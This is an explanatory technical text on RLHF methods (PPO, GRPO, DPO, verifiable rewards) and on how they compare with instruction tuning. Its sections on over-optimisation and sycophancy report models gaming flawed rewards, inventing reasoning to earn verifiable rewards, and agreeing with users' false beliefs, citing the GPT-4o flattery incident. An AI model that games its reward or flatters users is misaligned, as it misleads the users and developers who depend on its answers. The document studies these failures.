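With $\beta = 1$, we multiply the three probabilities by 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which gives 1.63, 2.22 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum, 3.95, gives the column in the table. Halving $\beta$ squares the multipliers, which raises B's share to 78%.

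Training has done something useful here, because the evasive answer has nearly disappeared. It has also made the long answer the most common one, although A is just as good. The extra point for B came from the reward model, and the optimisation had no way of knowing that it was undeserved. (Why reward models tend to give such points is a matter for the section on response length.)

The penalty stops the policy from always choosing B. Always choosing B would earn the full reward of 2, but the KL divergence would be $\log(1/0.3)$, or 1.20. With $\beta = 1$, the objective would be 0.80, which is lower than the 1.20 for the unchanged reference model and the 1.37 for the optimal policy.

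The formula multiplies reference probabilities, so it favours answers the reference model already gives reasonably often. An excellent answer with a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 5 has its weight multiplied by only 148 when $\beta = 1$. This is one reason instruction tuning comes first.

### How PPO and GRPO approach the optimum

Nobody can calculate $\pi^*$ directly for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion responses of just two tokens. Reinforcement learning therefore works from samples. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the algorithm raises the probability of answers that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the others.

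"Better than expected" refers to the reward after subtracting the penalty, $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the policy starts out identical to the reference model, so the penalised rewards are 1, 2 and 0, with an average of 1.2. Only B is above average, so B becomes more probable. As it does, its penalty grows, while A and C receive a bonus because they are now rarer than in the reference model. At the optimum, all three penalised rewards equal 1.37, so no answer is better than average and further updates cannot improve the policy.

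Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. It does this with a value model, another network that is usually about as large as the policy. The advantage is the difference between the reward that followed and the value model's prediction. PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable.

An estimate from a batch of samples is noisy, so a large step could do damage. PPO limits the step through its objective. With $\rho$ for the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the answer was sampled, and $\hat{A}$ for the advantage, PPO maximises the average of:

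$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}\big)$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10. Raising its probability above 0.12 doesn't improve the objective any further. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the interval, and that taking the minimum makes the result a pessimistic estimate of the improvement. If an update has pushed the probability in the wrong direction, the limit doesn't apply and training can still correct it.

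Clipping limits how far the policy moves from its most recent version in one round, while the KL penalty limits its overall distance from the reference model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. A value model takes up memory and computation, and it is hard to train for language because the reward usually arrives only at the last token. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

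$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If a group of four answers contains A, B, A and C, the rewards are 1, 2, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation 0.71, so the advantages are 0, 1.41, 0 and −1.41. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so training pushes the probability of B's tokens up and C's down. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but puts the KL penalty directly into the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

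The group has to be fairly large for its average to be a good baseline, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often takes far more samples per prompt than PPO. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, four answers whose rewards differ by hundredths get advantages as large as four whose rewards differ by whole points, so its target is not exactly the optimum above. GRPO still improved a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had instruction tuning in mathematics, raising its score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

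### DPO: the same optimum without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the optimum can be read backwards. Given a reward, it yields the best policy, so given a policy, it yields the reward for which that policy would be best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The term $\log Z(x)$ is the one that nobody can compute. But it is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, in which $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios of the policy's probability to the reference model's for the preferred and the rejected answer:

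$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big), \qquad h_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

We can check this with the three answers. With $\beta = 1$, B's probability rose from 0.3 to 0.56, a factor of 1.87, and A's fell from 0.6 to 0.41, a factor of 0.69. The natural logarithm of $1.87/0.69$ is about 1, which is the gap between their learned rewards.

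The policy now also serves as the reward model. Training needs only a fixed set of comparisons and the probabilities that two models assign to the answers in it, with no sampling and no value model. Each update raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The update is stronger when the policy's implied reward is higher for the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

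DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, but they can produce different models. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new answers from the current policy. DPO learns only from the answers in its dataset, which another model may have written. Its loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

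### Human judgments, AI judgments and programs

The objective does not require the reward to come from people. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the comparisons and the rest of the procedure stays the same. AI comparisons are much cheaper than human ones, but they change what the reward measures. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the target as a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values, so the policy can learn to exploit the AI judge's blind spots and stylistic preferences.

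A verifiable reward replaces the reward model with a program that, for example, checks a final answer or runs software tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and kept the rest of the RLHF objective unchanged. By 2025, RLVR had become a leading way to improve models at maths and code, according to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025).

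If a program gave the two correct answers in the example a reward of 1 and the evasive one 0, the optimal probabilities with $\beta = 1$ would be 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. A would remain twice as probable as B, because the program doesn't score length. It doesn't score clarity or tone either, and no such program exists for most of the requests that InstructGPT's users made.

Checking only the outcome also leaves the reasoning unchecked. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can earn a verifiable reward by guessing and inventing reasoning to precede the guess. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* lists further side effects of this kind of training, including that models less often decline to answer when they should and that their confidence becomes a worse guide to their accuracy.

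The choice of reward is independent of the choice of algorithm, although people often associate GRPO with verifiable rewards and PPO with human preferences. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, and *Tulu 3* used PPO with verifiable rewards.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model scores some answers higher than they deserve, and training the policy to score well pushes it towards those answers. As training continues, the reward can keep rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when stressing that the policy exploits a flaw in the reward model.

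Overoptimisation is expensive to observe because people have to keep judging the true quality of the answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model, which they treated as the "gold" standard and used to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

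Besides PPO, they used best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With either method, the gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted to each case, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

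Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Random error in the reward model can't fully explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high score then selects for noise as much as for quality, so each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average. Quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall. The fall therefore implies a worse kind of error, such as one that grows on answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

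Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty didn't change the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds, the penalty limits the damage a bad reward can do but doesn't improve the reward.

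This raises the question of how far a given amount of data allows the policy to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer it with a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are draws from a normal distribution and training amounts to picking a good draw. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as:

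$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The formula contains a logarithm because the best of many draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above it. The formula implies that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Permitting less divergence than this wastes data, and permitting more can lead to over-optimisation.

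In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on $M$ fitted well, with $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99, even when noise had reversed a third of the labels. Taken at face value, the predicted relationship implies that 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact shape of the curve. The experiments selected and reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy, and they used no human judges.

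Overoptimization still occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also described DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold score.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy comes from a flaw in the reward that originates with the labelers. Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think so but aren't sure. One answer agrees, and the other explains that muscle can't turn into fat. If labelers favour agreement even slightly, the reward model learns to favour it too.

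There is evidence that labelers favor answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) described pairs of answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness data with 23 features and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the labelers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

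Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out which pull prevails. Their analysis starts from the optimum $\pi^*$. For a prompt that contains a false belief, divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let $p$ be the reference model's probability of agreeing, and let $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ be the averages of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the two groups, weighted by reference probability. The probability of agreeing then changes by:

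$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Sycophancy increases on a prompt exactly when $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the larger average. When $\beta$ is large, training changes the policy only a little, and the condition becomes that agreeing answers have the higher mean reward.

The factor $p(1-p)$ means that training hardly changes a model that almost always gives the same answer. Suppose agreement earns one point more reward than correction, and $\beta = 1$. Training then raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 54% for one reference model, but only from 1% to 2.7% for another.

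How often labelers choose agreement doesn't determine whether training will increase it. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 1, the tenth is absurd and has a reward of −10, and every correction has a reward of 0. Agreement would win about 66% of comparisons, but its mean reward would be −0.1, so very light training would reduce it. Under stronger training, with $\beta = 1$, the absurd answers almost disappear and the plausible ones gain enough that agreement increases overall. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that whether agreement rises or falls can depend on how strongly the policy is optimised.

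Their experiments used factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher mean reward. They then applied best-of-$n$ sampling to an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model. As the theory predicts, sycophancy rose with $n$ on the prompts where agreement had the higher mean reward and fell on the others. A version of the same model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned one.

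The paper's title therefore overstates its result, since on most prompts the reward was higher for correcting the user. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, likewise interprets the analysis as showing that whether RLHF increases or reduces sycophancy depends on bias in the comparisons. The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain, because the researchers used different instructions to obtain the two kinds of answer. Some of the difference in reward may be due to an encouraging tone, or to length, which they didn't control.

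Shapira and colleagues suggest that labelers might favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, they conjecture, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. An incident from April 2025 fits this conjecture. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after users complained of extravagant praise. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

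More recent work suggests that preference data plays a smaller and more local role in sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded answers in three public preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) raises a problem with the usual measure of sycophancy, the share of answers that a model changes under pressure. That share depends on how far the user's claim moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer initially, and post-training changes the firmness far more. The measured rate can therefore change without the model having learned to defer to users.

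Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop RLHF from increasing sycophancy, in the sense of keeping the policy as close as possible to ordinary RLHF's optimum. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Where $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the larger average, the penalty is:

$$\lambda(x) = \beta \log \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

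In the example where agreement rose from 30% to 54%, the penalty is 1 and returns the rate to 30%, its level before RLHF, but doesn't reduce it further. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the penalty, which would require a detector that recognises even implied agreement and a way to know which of the users' beliefs are false.

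## Whether RLHF adds anything to instruction tuning

RLHF can make a model flatter its users and exploit flaws in its reward, so developers need good evidence that it improves on instruction tuning alone. Human judges tend to prefer the answers of models trained with RLHF, but the cause of the improvement is harder to establish because adding RLHF usually also means adding data, prompts and computation.

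### InstructGPT against instruction tuning alone

The original comparison comes from InstructGPT, for which Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and had labelers compare the results of each training stage. Instruction tuning used about 13,000 prompts, and RLHF added 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The test prompts came from customers who had contributed no training data.

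Labelers ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a good prefix, then the instruction-tuned model, and the RLHF models highest. The table shows how often labelers preferred InstructGPT to other versions of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

| Compared with | Share preferring InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (±3) |
| GPT-3 with a good prefix | 71% (±4) |
| GPT-3 tuned on OpenAI's demonstrations | 73.4% (±2) |
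| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's data | 78% (±4) |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0's data | 79% (±4) |

Only the comparison with the model tuned on OpenAI's demonstrations isolates the effect of RLHF. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate in that comparison corresponds to a reward about 1 point higher under the Bradley-Terry model. The demonstrations seem to have added less than that. InstructGPT beat the instruction-tuned model about as often as it beat GPT-3 with a good prefix, so the instruction-tuned model and GPT-3 were probably similar in quality, even though labelers ranked the instruction-tuned one higher.

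In the best-known result, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF either, because InstructGPT had also been instruction-tuned.

The comparisons with FLAN and T0 are mainly evidence about demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Both models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prefix, but worse than the model tuned on OpenAI's roughly 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between academic tasks and customers' requests, and to the limited variety of the academic inputs. A reader who saw only the 78% and 79% figures could easily credit RLHF with an improvement that came partly from better-chosen demonstrations.

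The instruction-tuned model was a reasonably strong baseline. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass through the data, but Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving, and they used the reward model to choose the final version. However, RLHF had the benefit of the time labelers spent ranking answers to 33,000 prompts. A stricter test would have had them spend that time writing more demonstrations for instruction tuning. Longer answers may also have inflated the win rates, as a later section explains.

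Most of the other improvements that Ouyang and colleagues report are relative to GPT-3, so they show the effect of both stages together. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarisation, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the difference disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. The model with instruction tuning alone was the least toxic, but labelers liked its outputs least on this test, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect it wrote very short or broken text.

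### Losses on academic tasks

RLHF made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several academic datasets, including the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP and a French-to-English translation set. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and worried that it would encourage people to use unaligned models that were better at these tasks.

Their remedy was to keep practising next-token prediction during reinforcement learning. With $J(\pi)$ for the usual RLHF objective, and $z$ for a passage of pretraining text, the new objective is:

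$$J(\pi) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ sets how much weight the pretraining task gets during RLHF. Including this task reduced the performance drops on every dataset, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. It still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labelers liked its answers about as much as before. The name InstructGPT normally refers to this version of the model.

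Increasing the KL penalty worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. Using GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. A likely reason is that the penalty measures divergence only on the policy's answers to customers' prompts. A policy can stay close to its reference model on those prompts and still get worse at translation, whereas the added term trains it directly on a wide range of text.

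### Olmo 3, stage by stage

More recent models are trained in more stages, and developers rarely publish results for each one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, does report them. The institute used instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO to train two kinds of model: Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. For Instruct, the three stages used about 2.15 million, 260,000 and 172,000 prompts, respectively.

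This differs from RLHF as OpenAI practised it. DPO has no separate reward model, and most of the comparisons were made without judging the answers. For each prompt, Ettinger and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3 32B, write the preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, write the rejected one. For Instruct, they added pairs chosen by a GPT model. In the reinforcement learning stage, which had no KL penalty, programs checked maths, code and compliance with precise instructions, while Qwen3 32B scored chat answers from 0 to 1.

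The table gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter models after each stage. AIME 2025 is a maths competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, IFBench tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and PopQA tests factual recall. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare chat answers, correcting for length.

| Test | Instruct: tuned | + DPO | + RL | Think: tuned | + DPO | + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
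| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |
| PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 |

Both later stages clearly added something, but in different ways. DPO improved judged chat quality the most, and reinforcement learning then reversed some of that gain. For Think, it reversed all of the gain, although the IFBench score nearly doubled. AlpacaEval 2 scores typically varied by little more than a point between repeated runs, so a drop of almost ten points isn't noise. The drop seems to come from optimising mainly for things a program can check.

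Ettinger and colleagues also tested the stages separately on the 7-billion-parameter Think model. Its average score over ten tests was 70.1 after instruction tuning, 72.7 after adding DPO, 71.9 after adding reinforcement learning instead, and 74.1 after adding both. Each figure comes from a single run.

One of their experiments used the same answers as both demonstrations and the preferred answers in comparisons. When they tuned an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model further on Qwen3 32B's answers, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used DPO to teach the original model to prefer those answers to Qwen3 0.6B's, its average rose to 72.9.

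This is surprising, because Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 and would seem to be worth imitating. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that its answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from. They suggest that a comparison's value depends on the difference between the two answers, so a pair can be useful even when neither answer is a good example to copy. As evidence, they report that their first attempt at having a GPT model choose between answers brought no improvement, probably because nearly all the answers came from strong models and were too alike. The comparisons became useful once the researchers made sure that the rejected answers were bad.

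### The argument for RLHF and its weak points

The usual argument for RLHF has three premises: people can judge answers more easily than they can write them, a reward model can learn these judgments and apply them accurately to new answers, and optimising against the reward model produces better answers than those in the demonstrations.

People can plausibly judge poems and summaries more easily than they can write them, but an easy judgment can be a poor one. A labeler can choose between two medical answers in seconds by picking the more confident one, while checking whether either is true may take as long as writing a third. When judging well is as hard as writing well, comparisons lose their main advantage. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labelers to skip comparisons that required expertise the labelers lacked, though labelers sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests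 in languages they didn't speak.

The evidence for the second premise is stronger than the reward models' raw accuracy suggests. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted labelers' choices 72.4% of the time, or 69.6% for labelers outside the training group, but labelers agreed with each other only slightly more often. In the earlier illustration, each labeler reached the common verdict about 84% of the time. By the same reasoning, the reward models would reach it about 83% of the time, or 79% for the outside group. They would be nearly as reliable as a single labeler and could score as many answers as training required.

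However, those figures cover new labelers, not new kinds of answer. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards answers that the reward model rates unusually highly, and the reward model's mistakes are concentrated among those answers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality fell while the learned reward kept rising. The premise therefore holds only for answers similar enough to the ones that people compared.

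Labelers preferred Stiennon and colleagues' summaries to the human-written references, which supports the third premise. One objection is that no reward can bring out an approach that the reference model never finds, which follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Another is that a developer could get better demonstrations instead, for instance from a stronger model. The Olmo 3 experiment partly answers the second objection, because further imitation of a stronger model did harm in that case. But the experiment involved one set of answers and a model that had already had a lot of instruction tuning, so it doesn't show that better demonstrations would have failed too.

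### Two ways to use the same comparisons

Even if all three premises hold, it isn't obvious why RLHF needs a reward model, since DPO doesn't use one. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. Sampling new answers doesn't add any either, because the reward model scores them rather than a person.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Any policy $\pi$ defines a reward, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, so it is possible to fit a policy to comparisons directly, by putting that reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. Call the best-fitting policy $\hat\pi$. The alternative is to fit a reward model $\hat r$ first and then use reinforcement learning. The theorem assumes that:

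- the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that policies define, and no others;
- both kinds of training find the exact optimum;
- there is no reference model, and reinforcement learning instead maximises expected reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are.

Under these assumptions, fitting the reward model means minimising the same loss over the same set of functions as fitting the policy. The result must therefore be the same, so $\hat r(x,y) = \log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$. (For simplicity, the proof takes the optimum to be unique.) Reinforcement learning then produces a policy with probabilities proportional to $e^{\hat r}$:

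$$\pi_{\text{RLHF}}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\hat r(x,y')}} = \frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} \hat\pi(y' \mid x)} = \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

The last step holds because the probabilities in $\hat\pi$ add up to 1. Sampling and scoring therefore give the same policy as direct fitting, regardless of how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result with a reference model, where direct fitting becomes DPO, under the further assumption that the model being trained can represent the best policies.

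They also analyze SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. They prove that with a linear loss, SPIN's average update is identical to that of instruction tuning. This is because the model's probabilities always add up to 1, so pushing down its own answers in proportion to how often it gives them has no effect on average. Turning demonstrations into comparisons therefore doesn't automatically add anything.

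### Why reinforcement learning won anyway

Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the two routes were equal in practice, using Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries and open Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one set of policies on the human comparisons with ordinary DPO, which is offline because its answers are fixed in advance. For the online method, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same instruction-tuned model. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. Using DPO in both cases removed the difference between optimisers, but it also made the online method a simplified form of RLHF, without PPO.

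With GPT-4o as the judge, the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether the researchers used all the comparisons or only a fraction of them. A round of online training with no new human data also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO.

Both methods used human comparisons, so this experiment shows which of two ways of using preference data works better. It doesn't test whether comparisons are better than demonstrations.

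Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap before proposing their own. A policy may learn more from its own answers, but that doesn't explain where the advantage comes from, because the reward model had learned to score those answers from the original comparisons. Both methods used the same form of regularisation, which counts against the idea that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close enough to the reference model. If extra answers made the optimisation easier, more of them should help, but nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training barely changed the win rate.

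Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset in which every summary came from the instruction-tuned model and GPT-4o chose the winners. On this dataset, online training from the instruction-tuned model only matched offline DPO, which gives the idea some support. But a round of online training after offline DPO still helped.

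The last rival explanation, that reward models score unfamiliar answers more accurately than policies do, can't explain all of the results. Ordinary reward models were better than the rewards implied by DPO policies at picking the best of several new summaries, as this explanation predicts. But they were also more accurate on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, where it doesn't apply, even though both came from the same starting model and the same data.

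### The generation-verification gap

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging an answer can be simpler than producing one. They give the example of a maze, where judging a path only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing the right direction at every junction. A model could learn to judge from far fewer examples, even if it were large enough to learn either skill.

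On this account, the reward model learns a fairly simple rule for what makes a good summary. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only the policies that are best under some simple rule, a much smaller set than the full set of policies DPO has to search. The theorem still holds under its assumption that both searches find the policy and reward that fit the data best, but it doesn't establish which method does better on new prompts when training favours simple rules.

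If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. The researchers did find that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and that a larger one was no better.

They also predicted that the advantage of online training would disappear when judging was as hard as writing, and tried to create this situation in two ways. First, they shortened the task to two-word summaries, which left hardly any writing to do. Online training then improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. Second, they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the human-written summary, and anyone who knows it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement here, while more offline DPO still helped slightly.

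Both predictions came true, but they are not very strong tests. When a summary is two words long, there may be little to gain from any training method. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model had no access to the human-written summary for a new post, so its scores may have been too inaccurate to help under any theory. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against this explanation.

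The explanation fits the first premise of the argument for RLHF well, but it also limits where that premise applies. It implies that RLHF should help most with long answers whose quality is easy to recognise, and least where recognising a good answer takes the same knowledge as writing one. The advantage should also vanish with unlimited comparisons, because these would determine the best policy without a reward model.

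### Memorising and generalising

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that reinforcement learning teaches skills that transfer to new tasks, whereas supervised tuning teaches a model to repeat its examples. Their evidence came from synthetic tasks with rewards that a program could verify. They didn't use preferences, so even if the claim is right, it supports RLHF only by analogy.

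The half of the claim about supervised tuning now looks too strong. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned base models on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions and correct final answers, then tested them on other subjects. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had improved greatly at maths but hardly at all at some other tasks, and had become worse at following instructions. This matched earlier reports. But after eight passes, its scores on several tests had recovered and risen above the base model's. The final model scored 55.1% on programming problems, up from 37.5%, and 63.3% on graduate-level science questions, up from 44.1%.

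Repetition seems to have mattered more than the number of different examples. With the same number and size of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, while one pass through 20,000 gave 48.0%. Researchers who stop training early could therefore mistake unfinished training for a failure to generalise.

Results also depended on the data and the model. Tuning on a collection of lower-quality maths solutions cut the programming score to 20.4%, well below its starting point. Tuning on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game instead raised it to 43.8%, which suggests that the model had learned habits such as checking its work and backtracking rather than particular facts. Smaller models tended to produce similarly long solutions without the same benefit. Training on long reasoning also made models less safe, because they sometimes reasoned their way to harmful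 answers, for instance by concluding that the request was for educational purposes.

Ren and colleagues' results show that supervised tuning can generalise, but not that it generalises as well as reinforcement learning would have from the same starting point. The skills also had checkable answers, so the results provide little evidence about tone, tact or the other qualities RLHF is supposed to teach.

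### Reinforcement learning on demonstrations

Most comparisons of instruction tuning and RLHF change both the data and the training procedure. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) changed only the training procedure. Their method, reinforcement learning with supervised reward (RLSR), uses demonstrations as the source of a reward. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a separate model turns each answer, and the demonstrated one, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The closer an answer's embedding is to the demonstration's, the higher its reward.

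Unlike the ordinary loss, this reward can be higher for a harmless rewording than for a serious mistake. If the demonstration is "The film was superb", RLSR can reward "The movie was great" for its similar meaning. How well this works depends on the embedding model, which might also rate "The film was terrible" as quite similar.

The researchers tuned Llama and Qwen models on two sets of 100,000 demonstrations. In the example they highlight, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 21.01% after instruction tuning, 26.34% after RLSR, and 30.73% after instruction tuning followed by RLSR. RLSR with a small embedding model beat instruction tuning on 9 to 16 of 18 other benchmarks, depending on the model and the data.

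RLSR won many of those comparisons because instruction tuning lowered the model's original score, while RLSR roughly preserved it. Before any tuning, the Qwen model scored 81.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Instruction tuning on one of the datasets lowered this to 73.5%, while RLSR raised it to 83.2%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Llama model fell from 65.4% to 57.0% with instruction tuning, but only to 65.0% with RLSR. Instruction tuning also used different software and learning rates ten to thirty times higher, so a lower learning rate might have avoided some of the losses.

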